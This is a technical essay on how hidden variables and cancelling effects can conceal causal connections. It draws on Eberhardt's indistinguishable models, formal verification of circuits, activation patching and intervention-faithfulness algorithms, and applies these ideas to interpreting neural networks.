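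Ordinary training leaves very few weights at exactly zero, but training can force them there. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. They define a connection as a non-zero weight between two nodes, such as a neuron and a channel of the residual stream, so inspecting the weights gives a complete list of connections, and no experiment could find another. In one model, two neurons and two attention channels do most of the computation needed to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. These four nodes have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9.

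This certainty comes from models that Gao and colleagues describe as extremely inefficient to train and run. They had difficulty scaling these models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. A zero weight also rules out only a direct connection, since one neuron may still affect another through a third.

Non-zero weights are less conclusive, because their effects can cancel. Suppose a component has two hidden units that both compute max(0, x), and it outputs their difference. All four of its weights are non-zero, yet the output is always 0. Even without cancellation, the size of an effect has to be measured. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed individual non-zero weights from two sparse and two dense models and measured how much the models' prediction error changed on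 ordinary text. The changes ranged from more than 10⁻³ to less than 10⁻⁶, and those below 10⁻⁶ were too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

A provable bound can rule out an effect even when the weight is not zero. In the earlier unit y = max(0, x + h − 5), if x and h always lie between 0 and 2, their sum is at most 4, so x + h − 5 is at most −1 and y is always 0. This proof covers infinitely many settings, which no number of experiments could do. But simple bounds can fail to rule out an effect that is absent. The component max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs 0. For x between 0 and 2, however, the same kind of arithmetic puts each term between 0 and 2 and the output between −2 and 2. It misses the cancellation because it treats the terms as if they could vary separately.

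### What formal work on circuits can guarantee

Neural network verifiers are programs that apply more refined versions of this arithmetic to a whole network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used one to search for circuits. They placed a copy of the circuit beside the full network, fed both the same input, and had the verifier prove that the two outputs stayed within a chosen tolerance for every input in a continuous region around the examples.

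They compared this, in small vision networks for four datasets, with the usual method of checking agreement only on sampled inputs. Depending on the dataset, 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits found by sampling kept their agreement across the whole region. All the circuits found with the verifier did, and they were only slightly larger. Sampling took less than half a second per circuit, while the verifier took 3 to 50 minutes.

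Hadad and colleagues also proved a guarantee that comes closer to showing that a connection is absent. It bounds how far the output can move from the full model's output for every combination of values that the components outside the circuit could take as the input varies over a region. This is far stronger than testing a few patches, but a connection can still exist if its effect stays within the bound.

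The test can also miss cancellation. Suppose two components outside the circuit always output z and −z, and the model adds them together. The pair contributes 0 whichever input the patch comes from, so the circuit passes even though each component on its own affects the output. One of the paper's further results requires the range of patches to include mixtures of values from different inputs. A mixture such as z from one input and −z′ from another would not cancel, so the circuit would fail.

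Tests that remove one component at a time can also lead to the opposite error, in which unnecessary components look necessary. In a toy example from the same paper, the full model outputs a binary value x₂, and a proposed circuit computes the exclusive-or of x₂, x₁ and a second copy of x₁. The two copies cancel because the exclusive-or of equal values is 0. Removing only one copy breaks the circuit, so each looks necessary, but removing both leaves x₂, which matches the model perfectly.

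*Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method for proving that a discovered circuit stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. A circuit with this guarantee could still omit a real connection in every version of the dataset.

Proofs become harder as networks grow, because bounds loosen as they pass through the layers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum levels of accuracy for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated with no pattern to exploit. A proof has to allow for all such errors pointing the same way, even if in practice they mostly cancel out.

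Researchers have applied some of this work to language models, one layer at a time. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the simpler networks that researchers train to stand in for parts of a model such as GPT-2. They searched for inputs on which a stand-in differed greatly from the model, which gave a lower limit on the worst error, and used a verifier to prove an upper limit. In layer 1 of GPT-2, they could typically prove that one kind of stand-in differed from the model by less than 1 in every coordinate. Both the errors they found and the limits they could prove grew in later layers. Retraining the stand-in for layer 6 with the verifier's bounds as part of the objective cut its proven limit by about 90 per cent. The verifiers could not yet handle the whole model, so they built each layer's range of activations from samples, and the proofs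 don't cover inputs that push a layer outside that range.

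## Causes that disappear when hidden variables are averaged over

The leave-one-out test can hold fixed only the variables the researcher has included. If an omitted variable determines whether a cause raises or lowers its effect, the increases and decreases can average to zero. The test then shows no change, even though the cause makes a difference in every case.

### A fair coin that hides a cause

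The simplest example in Eberhardt, who credits it to Dominik Janzing, has two observed binary variables, s and r, and a coin w that nobody sees. Variable s is a direct cause of r, but the coin determines the direction of its effect:

- If w = 0, changing s from 0 to 1 raises the probability that r = 1 from 0.2 to 0.8.
- If w = 1, the same change lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2.

This is a noisy exclusive-or, because r is usually 1 when exactly one of s and w is 1. If the coin is fair, the probability that r = 1 is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, whether s is 0 or 1. An experimenter who randomises s therefore sees no change in how often r is 1. Setting r doesn't help, because it cuts r off from its causes. The leave-one-out test doesn't help either, because there is no third variable to hold fixed.

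The two-coin example that Marx and colleagues describe has the same structure, but all three of its variables are visible, and the dependence among them reveals the cause, evidence that would be lost if one coin were hidden.

The example works only if the coin is exactly fair. If w = 1 in 60 per cent of cases, the probability that r = 1 is 0.44 when s = 1 and 0.56 when s = 0. An experiment with 300 cases for each value of s would probably detect the difference.

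### Two models that no hard intervention can tell apart

Eberhardt's main example, which doesn't need a fair coin, consists of two models, T (for triangle) and C (for chain), with three observed binary variables, x, y and z, and two hidden ones, u and v. In both models, x causes y and y causes z, while u influences x and z, and v influences y and z. The only difference is that x also directly causes z in T.

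The numbers in the two models differ only when u, x and y are all 1. In that case, the probability that z = 1 is 0.8 in model C. In model T, it is 0.65 if v = 1 and 0.9 if v = 0. The table shows what happens when u = 1 and an experimenter holds y at 1.

| Hidden variable v | Share of cases | P(z = 1) with x = 0, both models | P(z = 1) with x = 1, model C | P(z = 1) with x = 1, model T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
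| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last average is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.26 + 0.54 = 0.8. In both models, x has no direct effect when u = 0 or when y is held at 0. The leave-one-out test therefore finds no arrow from x to z in either model, which is correct for C but wrong for T.

Passive data don't help either. When x = 1, the probability that y = 1 is 0.8 for both values of v, so seeing y = 1 gives no information about v, and the weights in the average stay at 0.4 and 0.6. Eberhardt lists seven distributions over x, y and z: the passive one, those from intervening on each variable alone, and those from intervening on each pair. The two models agree on all seven, so even unlimited data from every possible randomised trial on these variables could not tell them apart.

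The hidden effect can be as large as possible. Eberhardt gives a version in which u and v are fair coins that determine everything else. When u and y are both 1, changing x from 0 to 1 switches z from 0 to 1 if v = 1, and from 1 to 0 if v = 0. A network is similar, because its only randomness is in the choice of inputs.

Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, uses a case of this kind to argue that randomised trials cannot be a gold standard for causal discovery without further assumptions. An appendix gives a variant in which x directly affects z for every combination of the hidden variables u and v. With x and y at 1, the probability that z = 1 is 0.825, 0.775, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on u and v, instead of 0.8. Because u and v are again fair coins, the four values average to 0.8, and no experiment on x, y and z reveals the arrow from x to z.

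### Why this is not a case of cancelling paths

In the worked example with x, h and y, two paths had opposite effects, and holding h fixed closed one path and revealed the effect of the other. In model T, setting x and y removes the arrow between them and the arrows into them from the hidden variables. The direct arrow is then the only path from x to z, so the positive and negative contributions both come from it, at different values of v.

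A lack of causal sufficiency doesn't explain the failure to detect the arrow from x to z either. In passive data u and v are hidden common causes, but once the experimenter sets x and y, u and v influence only z and act as ordinary noise. The interventions restore causal sufficiency, yet they still don't reveal the arrow. Measuring v would reveal it. With y held at 1, raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the probability that z = 1 from 0.8 to 0.755 among cases with v = 1, and raises it from 0.8 to 0.83 among the rest.

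Model T satisfies the standard faithfulness assumption, because x, y and z show no independences in passive data, but it violates a stronger version that also covers the distributions produced by interventions. Eberhardt shows that Meek's argument extends to this version, so exact violations still have zero volume. But as with cancelling paths, a near-violation is enough to mislead anyone with a finite sample.

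A different kind of experiment, called a soft intervention, can distinguish the models. It changes how a variable responds to its usual causes without cutting it off from them. For example, giving every study participant an extra $5,000 is a soft intervention on income, because education and other causes still influence income.

Suppose that when x and v are both 1, a scientist raises the probability that y = 1 from 0.8 to 0.85. Among cases where x and y are both 1, the share with v = 1 then rises from 40 to about 41.5 per cent. This gives the value 0.65 slightly more weight, so when u = 1 the average in model T falls to about 0.796. The probability that x, y and z are all 1 becomes 0.24856 in model T and 0.24928 in model C.

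This works in principle, but the difference between those two probabilities is so small that a standard test at the 5 per cent level would need about 2.8 million samples for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The scientist also has to choose the right soft intervention. Changing how x responds to u doesn't separate the models, and neither does changing only how often y = 1 when v = 1 and x = 0.

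### The gap in Lemma 1

A fair coin is also a counterexample to Lemma 1 of Kenton and colleagues, the claim that the leave-one-out procedure always returns the correct graph. Let N be a noise term that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let V = W xor N, which is 1 when exactly one of W and N is 1.

If N = 0, V copies W, and if N = 1, V takes the opposite value. The equation for V depends on W, so the graph has an arrow from W to V. But the procedure compares the distribution of V under do(W = 0) with its distribution under do(W = 1), and V is 1 half the time under both, so the procedure returns no arrow. N affects only V, so the failure isn't caused by a hidden common cause.

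Arrows are defined in terms of equations, but the procedure compares distributions. We therefore have to assume that if changing a cause changes the result of a variable's equation, it also changes the variable's distribution for at least one setting of the other variables. This is a faithfulness assumption about experiments, and it is much weaker than the usual one because it has to hold only when the researcher has fixed everything else.

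Assuming that the noise is added to a number, as in the linear example, also closes the gap, because a change in the cause then shifts the whole distribution and cannot stay hidden. Alternatively, we could define an arrow as a change in the distribution. The lemma would then be true by definition, but W would no longer count as a cause of V.

*Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the abstract of the later journal version, describes the algorithm as working "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The 2022 abstract had no such condition. The new wording could include the missing assumption but doesn't state it.

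The gap does not seem to affect the main theorem of the 2022 paper, which is about finding agents and has its own assumptions. One is that experimenters can replace the rule for any variable with any deterministic function of its direct causes. Replacing V = W xor N with V = W removes the coin N and reveals the arrow from W to V. Kenton and colleagues also assume that agents always choose an optimal decision rule and break ties in a fixed order, which rules out a coin flip in the choice itself. So the theorem is probably sound, but only because it makes assumptions that the lemma claims not to need.

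### Replaying a run with the same noise

A researcher who can rerun a system with the same noise can compare individual runs instead of distributions. When W changes from 0 to 1 and N stays fixed, V rises by 1 if N = 0 and falls by 1 if N = 1. These changes average to zero over many runs, but each one is nonzero, so a single pair of runs is enough to show that the arrow from W to V exists.

Kenton and colleagues define the potential response of a variable as the value it takes under a given intervention for a given setting of the noise. If the procedure compares potential responses instead of distributions and also searches over settings of the noise, the test matches their definition of an arrow and Lemma 1 becomes true.

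In a network, this comparison works as long as the replay is exact. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a patching study of why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, checked this by running the replay with nothing patched, which reproduced the unpatched probability exactly.

Without replay, hard interventions on W and V could not reveal the arrow from W to V, because the equations V = N and V = W xor N give the same distributions under every such intervention.

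### How hidden variables return in networks

Replay solves the problem when researchers look at individual activations in individual runs. But they often combine activations into larger units or average their results over many prompts, and whatever they leave out can hide a cause, as the coin did.

Suppose two neurons, a and b, belong to the same block, and a later component computes a − b. A researcher treats the block as one unit and describes it by its total activity, a + b. The total can rise from 0 to 1 because a becomes active, which raises the later component's output by 1, or because b does, which lowers it by 1. If both cases are equally common, the total has no effect on the output on average, even though each neuron affects it every time.

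The hidden variable here is which neuron supplies the activity. Replay alone cannot determine the total's effect, because the same change to the total has opposite results depending on which neuron changes. The researcher has to split the unit into its separate neurons. Patching the whole block avoids the ambiguity by copying both values, but it misses the effect if a and b change by the same amount between the two runs.

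Circuit researchers usually treat whole attention heads and whole multilayer perceptrons as single units. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used these units to test whether language models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for different token frequencies had different connections, but these connections were useful across all frequencies, and the researchers found no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms. They note that they did not test for specialisation among features inside a component, where opposite effects could cancel out.

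The circuits' apparent accuracy also depended on the level of detail. It rose by up to 85 percentage points when Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each selected component instead of only the selected connections.

Many researchers replace neurons with learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. These features describe the activation but not the computation that follows, so some researchers use a transcoder, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a sparse approximation of what a perceptron does to its input. Neither method is exact. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the two at three depths of FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator. With the same number of active features, the transcoders' errors were similar to the autoencoders' or modestly smaller, but both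 left part of the perceptron's output unexplained.

That unexplained remainder can be the hidden variable. Suppose a feature f is 0 or 1, the remainder e is +1 or −1, and a later part of the network computes f × e. Two ReLU units can do this, since f × e equals max(0, f + e − 1) − max(0, f − e − 1) in all four cases. Turning the feature on changes the output by +1 or −1, depending on the remainder, so the average effect is zero if the two values are equally common.

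Discarding the remainder is worse, because it sets e = 0 and the output is then 0 whether the feature is on or off. The feature appears to have no effect in any run, not just on average. A researcher who keeps the remainder at its recorded value in each run will still see the changes of +1 and −1.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that training a dictionary to reconstruct activations rewards it for capturing variation that the model never uses. The dictionary could therefore have a low overall error and still miss something small that the model depends on.

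### Averaging over prompts

Averaging over prompts can hide an effect even if the researcher studies single neurons. Suppose a component always adds 1 to a model's preference for "are" over "is", and the researcher measures the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one. The component raises this score by 1 when the subject is plural and lowers it by 1 when the subject is singular. The hidden variable is whether the subject is singular or plural. Balancing a test set is usually good practice, but here equal numbers of singular and plural subjects make the component's average effect on the score zero.

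Some procedures average both the activations they insert and the effects they measure. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) measures how much each attention head helps a model infer a rule from examples. A clean prompt might pair hot with cold and big with small, then ask for the partner of "clean". A corrupted prompt pairs house with cold and eagle with small. The researchers copied a head's average activation over clean runs into the corrupted runs, measured the change in the probability of the right answer, "dirty", and averaged that change over prompts and datasets.

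This is a sensible way to find heads that help across many tasks, but a head that helps on half of the prompts and hurts equally on the rest would score zero. The first average can lose information too. If a head's output is +1 in half of the clean runs and −1 in the other half, the researchers copy a value of 0.

Epidemiologists know this kind of reversal well. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which alcohol appeared to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and prevent it in older ones. The paper argues that activation patching has a similar problem, because a component's measured effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

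Suppose the feature f and remainder e from the earlier example are both 1 on a clean prompt, while f = 0 and e = −1 on a corrupted one. Copying the corrupted f into the clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so f seems to contribute +1. Copying the clean f into the corrupted run lowers the output from 0 to −1, so f seems to contribute −1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between these two results, here 2, the interaction effect.

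They measured attention heads in both directions and compared the two rankings. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ by a single word, the rank correlation was 0.996. For a task about which of two years is greater, with prompts that differ more, it was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 XL it fell to 0.10. Interaction means that a head's effect on one prompt can be a poor guide to its effect on another. For the effect to average to zero, effects of opposite sign must also occur in the right proportions.

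The problem may not show up in benchmarks. Researchers often test circuit-discovery methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, where they know the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method that passes these tests may still fail on a trained model.

Splitting the prompts by the hidden variable recovers the effects. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which a cue determines whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six of these models, directly removing components had shown that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and comparing the circuits for the two cues revealed the same difference.

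This requires knowing which variable to split on. A researcher who doesn't know can still look at the individual effects before averaging them. In the verb example, the mean effect is 0, but the mean absolute value of the effect is 1.

### Is an undetectable cause still a cause?

A pragmatist can deny that model T poses a problem. Woodward defines direct causation relative to a set of variables, so x can be a direct cause of z relative to a set that includes u and v but not relative to x, y and z alone. Similarly, the grill's knob is a direct cause of the flame only if the model omits the gas level. If no intervention on the chosen variables reveals an effect, there seems little point in insisting that it exists.

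Joshi and colleagues hold a related view of interpretability, that what someone can discover about a model depends on how they can interact with it. They compare this to telling apart two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference.

Eberhardt replies that the soft intervention on y reveals the arrow in model T without anyone measuring u or v. So a scientist can demonstrate a direct effect that, according to the pragmatist, does not exist relative to the variables in use.

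The comparison with the grill is also imperfect. Adding the gas level turns the knob from a direct cause of the flame into an indirect one, because the gas level lies between them. Adding u and v makes x a direct cause of z when before it was only an indirect one, even though neither variable lies on a path from x to z.

The pragmatist could widen the definition to include soft interventions, but Eberhardt thinks this would make it much less appealing in practice. A soft intervention, unlike a hard one, often requires the experimenter to know what normally causes the variable. For example, changing how y responds to x only when v = 1 is hard to do, even though it is easy to write down. Assuming faithfulness or requiring linear equations would also exclude model T, but would exclude many real systems too. Eberhardt asks only that defenders of the definition state which extra assumptions they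 accept, and doesn't accuse Woodward of inconsistency.

The pragmatist's position seems weaker still for networks, where the hidden variables are usually ones the researcher chose to leave out. Examining the neurons separately will reveal the effect, and a change in the mix of inputs can reveal it without any new measurement. In the verb example, a component with no average effect on a balanced test set raises the correct verb's average score by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on text where 80 per cent of subjects are plural. Removing the component as irrelevant would make the model worse on that text.

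### Assuming that hidden effects do not balance

Another response is to assume that effects rarely cancel in this way. Soares and colleagues make this assumption in a principle about cancellation across the levels of a hidden variable, which they contrast with cancellation between paths. They consider a treatment X, an outcome Y, a hidden variable U and a background variable Z that the treatment does not affect. Suppose that, among people who received the same treatment, Z makes almost no difference to the outcome. This difference is a sum with one term for each level of U, so it could be near zero because large positive and negative terms cancel.

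Their First Naturalness Principle rules this out by requiring that when the sum is small, each term is also small, within a bound that shrinks with the sum. The noisy exclusive-or would violate the principle if we applied the same arithmetic to s and r. Changing s from 0 to 1 contributes 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = +0.3 when w = 0 and 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.3 when w = 1. These terms sum to 0, but neither is close to 0.

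Soares and colleagues defend the principle by arguing that normally nobody has a reason to arrange such a balance. In a hospital, for example, whoever assigns treatments would have to adjust them across the levels of U so that the terms offset one another. They allow for exceptions, such as someone who deliberately breaks the link between Z and Y for fairness. They also estimate the bound from randomised trials in similar settings, such as other hospitals, rather than fixing it in advance. This makes the principle more flexible than the faithfulness assumption, but it is of limited use where no comparable trials exist.

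Their defence doesn't carry over well to networks. People who build test sets do have a reason to balance them, and training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so opposing effects need not be a coincidence. But a researcher can usually record the hidden variable in a network, such as a neuron, a dictionary's remainder or a property of the prompt. After identifying it, they can calculate the separate terms instead of assuming those terms are small.

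## Weaker faithfulness assumptions for a limited number of interventions

Outside trained networks, experimenters can rarely fix more than one or two variables at once, let alone all but one. *The genetic interaction map of the human solute carrier superfamily* describes an unusually large experiment, in which researchers disabled every possible pair of 258 genes in a line of human cells. Testing these 33,153 pairs took 617,796 combinations of the guide molecules that direct the gene-editing enzyme, including controls. Across all human genes there are around 200 million possible pairs, according to *Double-CRISPR Knockout Simulation (DKOsim)*. A leave-one-out test on just the 258 genes would have to control 257 of them at a time, and the cells might well die, since in 183 of the 228 interactions the researchers found, losing both genes harmed the cells more than the separate losses would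 suggest.

Software is easier to experiment on. *Active causal structure learning with advice* (Choo, Gouleakis and Bhattacharyya, 2023) describes cloud applications built from many small programs that call one another. An operator can inject faults into any combination of these programs in a test copy, although users' behaviour remains a hidden common cause. The paper's discovery method limits how many variables each experiment sets, but it still assumes causal sufficiency and faithfulness. It finds the causal links in passive data and uses interventions only to determine their direction, so it never tests for a link that cancellation has hidden.

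Eberhardt shows in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* that, assuming faithfulness, causal sufficiency and no cycles, experiments that each set a single variable are enough to find the whole graph. Without causal sufficiency, every pair of variables may have a hidden common cause. In that worst case, finding a graph of n variables can take n experiments, one of which must set n − 1 variables at once, another at least n − 2, and so on.

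His example has the same variables as the triangle and chain discussed earlier, but different probabilities. Model D has a direct arrow from x to z, and model M does not. In both, x causes y and y causes z. A hidden fair coin u influences x and z, and another, v, influences y and z. The models differ only when x = 0 and y = 1. The probability that z = 1 is then always 0.8 in M, but in D it averages 0.815 when v = 1 and 0.74 when v = 0.

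If an experimenter sets only x = 0, v = 1 in 80 per cent of the cases where y turns out to be 1. The average in D over these cases is 0.8 × 0.815 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.8, the same as in M. If the experimenter also sets y = 1, the two values of v become equally common, and the average in D falls to 0.7775. No experiment on a single variable can distinguish the models, even though none of the distributions violates the faithfulness assumption.

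Assuming linearity is another way to avoid large experiments. In the worked example with x, h and y, raising x by one unit raises h by 2, and raising h by one unit raises y by 3. If x acted only through h, raising x by one unit would raise y by 6. But y doesn't change, so the direct effect of x on y must be −6. Eberhardt notes that single-variable experiments are enough for any linear model, even with cycles, hidden common causes and cancellation. Neural networks aren't linear, so this arithmetic doesn't generally work for them.

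### Intervention faithfulness

*Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions* (Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou, 2025) replaces the usual faithfulness assumption with a version of intervention faithfulness, the assumption that intervening on a variable changes the distribution of every variable causally downstream of it. In the paper's version, the change must exceed a threshold ε for downstream variables and stay below ε for variables that are not downstream.

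This assumption is enough to recover a causal order, in which every cause comes before its effects, if experimenters can intervene on each variable separately, even when there are hidden common causes. Chevalley and colleagues compared their algorithm with four others on simulated systems of 10, 30 and 100 variables, using 5,000 passive samples and 100 per intervention. With 30 variables, their algorithm produced the best orders in almost all settings. A causal order contains less information than a graph, because x, h, y is the correct order whether or not x has a direct arrow to y.

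Cancelling paths still violate the assumption. In the worked example, y is downstream of x, but y = 3n₂ + n₃ whatever value x takes. Chevalley and colleagues prove that random linear coefficients satisfy intervention faithfulness with probability one when ε = 0. This repeats the earlier defence that violations have zero volume, which is no more convincing here for systems that evolution or training has tuned.

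They also analyse a weaker condition, which requires only that intervening on a variable affects its children, the variables to which it has a direct arrow. They suggest that this covers cancelling paths. It does when the paths lead to a more distant effect, but not in the worked example, where y is a child of x.

### Requiring a response along a single path

Mazaheri and colleagues avoid the problem by not requiring a response where paths could cancel. They call B a most immediate child of A if an arrow from A to B is the only directed path between them. In the worked example, h is a most immediate child of x, but y is not, because x also reaches y through h.

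In a graph without cycles, every variable with children has at least one most immediate child. The earliest child in causal order is one, because a second path to it from the variable would have to pass through an even earlier child.

Intervention-immediacy faithfulness requires that intervening on a variable changes the distribution of each of its most immediate children. The same must hold when other variables are held fixed and removed from the graph. Fixing h leaves the direct arrow as the only path from x to y, so y becomes a most immediate child of x, and intervening on x must change its distribution. This requirement is met, since y falls by 6 for each unit increase in x.

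As written, the definition also covers adding several interventions at once, and their effects can again cancel. For example, if C = A − B and interventions raise both A and B by 1, C stays the same. The paper's algorithms add only one variable at a time to those already fixed, so they don't need this part of the definition.

### The algorithm on three genes

For the three genes in the example from Mazaheri and colleagues, the equations of the worked example become B = 2A + n₂ and C = 3B − 6A + n₃. If each intervention sets its variable to 1, these are the averages.

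| Experiment | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(A = 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| do(B = 1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| do(C = 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| do(A = 1, B = 1) | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The algorithm starts by intervening on each gene alone and recording its change set, the variables whose distributions change. Apart from the gene itself, A's change set contains only B, B's contains only C, and C's is empty. This gives the arrows A → B and B → C.

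Next, the algorithm takes the transitive closure, adding an arrow from one variable to another whenever a directed path connects them. This adds A → C, even though intervening on A had no visible effect on C. This works in general because a real arrow can go undetected only if there is another path to the same effect. That path begins with an earlier child, and going back through earlier children eventually leads to a most immediate child, which must respond to the intervention.

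The closure can also contain false arrows, so the algorithm tests each arrow while holding the effect's other candidate causes fixed. With B held at 1, adding the intervention on A moves the mean of C from 3 to −3, so A → C stays. With A held at 1, adding the intervention on B moves the mean of C from 0 to −3, so B → C stays too. A → B also stays, because B has no other candidate causes and intervening on A changed B at the start. The algorithm therefore recovers the true graph, which the PC algorithm failed to do.

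If A had no direct arrow to C, the closure would be the same. But with B fixed at 1, the mean of C would be 3 with or without the intervention on A, so the algorithm would delete A → C.

### How many variables must be set together

For n variables, the algorithm needs n experiments on single variables and at most two for each of the n(n − 1)/2 possible arrows, or at most n² in total. For the 156 components of GPT-2 Small, that is at most 24,336 experiments, whereas no computer could run the exhaustive leave-one-out test. Nearly all of the saving comes from testing each arrow at one setting of the other variables instead of at every setting.

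In this form the algorithm may have to set up to n − 1 variables at once. Mazaheri and colleagues give a second version that sets only enough variables to block every indirect path from the cause to the effect. By Menger's theorem, a standard result about graphs, the smallest number of variables needed equals the largest number of paths that share no intermediate variable. Let k be the largest such number for any two variables without a direct arrow between them. About n² experiments are enough if experimenters can set k + 1 variables together, k to block the paths and one to test the cause.

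With a smaller limit, some graphs remain indistinguishable. If experimenters can set only one variable at a time, the chain A → B → C and the triangle with an extra arrow A → C have the same closure. In general, the algorithm can't remove a false arrow if the number of separate indirect paths at least equals the limit, so a low limit produces extra arrows but no missing ones.

Cancellation in the triangle means that intervening on A leaves C unchanged, but this doesn't distinguish the triangle from a chain, which can behave the same way. Suppose that in a chain from A to B to C, C responds only when B exceeds 5. Intervening on A raises B from 0 to 1, and intervening on B sets it to 10. The intervention on A then changes B, and the intervention on B changes C, but the intervention on A doesn't change C.

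Mazaheri and colleagues suggest using independence tests on passive data to remove the remaining false arrows. In the chain, A and C are independent once B is known. This may help with cells, but it is of little use in a forward pass, because deterministic relations there make true arrows look removable too.

### How much weaker the assumption is

To compare the assumptions, Mazaheri and colleagues use linear models with normal noise and require every response to be large enough to detect. Under intervention-immediacy faithfulness, the mean of a most immediate child must change by at least λ for each unit change in its cause. They prove that this holds exactly when every coefficient is at least λ in size. Sums over competing paths don't matter, so the coefficients 2, 3 and −6 satisfy the assumption for any λ up to 2.

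If coefficients are uniform between −1 and 1, each has an absolute value below λ with probability λ, and the share of models that violate the condition is at most λ times the number of arrows. For ten arrows, the share is 65 per cent at λ = 0.1, 10 per cent at 0.01 and 1 per cent at 0.001. In the random graphs of Uhler and colleagues, which also had about ten arrows, the strong form of the usual assumption was violated in nearly 100, 90 and 70 per cent of cases at the same values of λ.

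The gap is large, but the percentages are not strictly comparable because λ is a correlation in one calculation and a response to an intervention in the other. Some of the advantage also comes from learning the causal order, which would help the older methods too. In a neural network, researchers already know this order.

### Results on simulated data

Mazaheri and colleagues tested their algorithm on random linear systems with ten variables and about 25 arrows. They drew 1,000 passive samples and 1,000 for each intervention, and counted the errors in each recovered graph. They compared their algorithm with two others that rely on independence tests: the PC algorithm, using interventions to direct the arrows, and IGSP, which searches over causal orders.

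With coefficients between −1 and 1, the results depended on how far each intervention shifted its variable. When the shift was one standard deviation of the noise, all the methods made similar numbers of errors. At five standard deviations, the new algorithm made fewer errors than both other methods if it could set two variables at once. At ten, with no limit on how many variables it could set at once, it made only about 4 errors.

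A further test, with coefficients between −0.1 and 0.1, provides little evidence about cancellation, although it was meant to show what happens when cancellation is likely. An indirect path through one intermediate variable contributes at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, too little to offset a typical direct coefficient of 0.05. The rival methods made about 15 to 19 errors, while the new algorithm made about 6 with a shift of five standard deviations. The rivals probably fail because a correlation of 0.05 is hard to detect in 1,000 samples, whereas a shift of five standard deviations produces a change of 0.25 through the same coefficient. The evidence that the algorithm works under exact cancellation therefore comes from the proof rather than these simulations.

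The new algorithm also gets more data than the others in the comparison, because it can request new experiments on several variables while they receive a fixed set. All the tests use synthetic data because, Mazaheri and colleagues say, no real datasets with large-scale interventions are available.

### Gates that are closed at the chosen setting

The algorithm assumes that each variable has one fixed hard intervention. This is natural for a gene knockout, but it causes problems when one variable controls whether another has any effect.

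For example, a grill could have only three variables, with flame = gas level × igniter, and each intervention could set its variable to 0. To test the arrow from gas level to flame, the algorithm that fixes all other candidate causes holds the igniter at 0. The flame is then 0 whatever the gas level, so the algorithm deletes a real arrow. It then tests the igniter, with no other candidate cause left to hold fixed. Switching the igniter off puts out the flame, so the algorithm keeps the arrow from igniter to flame. If it had tested the igniter first, it would have deleted that arrow instead.

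The version that fixes only blocking variables would keep both arrows, because the igniter isn't on a path from the gas level to the flame. But it fails if the variable that gates the effect is on such a path. If C = A × B and A also influences B, the algorithm has to fix B to test A → C. If B is fixed at 0, A has no effect on C, so the algorithm misses the arrow.

These failures are consistent with the theorems, because a closed gate violates intervention-immediacy faithfulness. But they weaken the case for calling the assumption mild. Paths cancel only when their coefficients match, whereas C = wAB is 0 at B = 0 for every w. The comparison with linear models could not show this, because linear models have no gates.

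Networks have many gates. For example, an attention head multiplies the information it copies by a weight that depends on other components, and a ReLU unit's output stays at 0 after any change that leaves its input below 0. Setting a unit to 0 also reveals nothing about its effects on an input where it is already 0. Researchers can try several values, but this requires some of the extra interventions that the assumption was supposed to avoid.

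### Coins and hidden causes

The earlier mechanism V = W xor N, with its hidden fair coin N, also violates the assumption, because the distribution of V doesn't change with W even though the arrow between them is the only path. Exact replay would reveal the arrow in a network, but Mazaheri and colleagues compare distributions. Their implementation compares only means, so it would also miss a cause that changes only the spread of its effect. They note that testing the whole distribution would detect such a cause, but this test would still miss the arrow from W to V.

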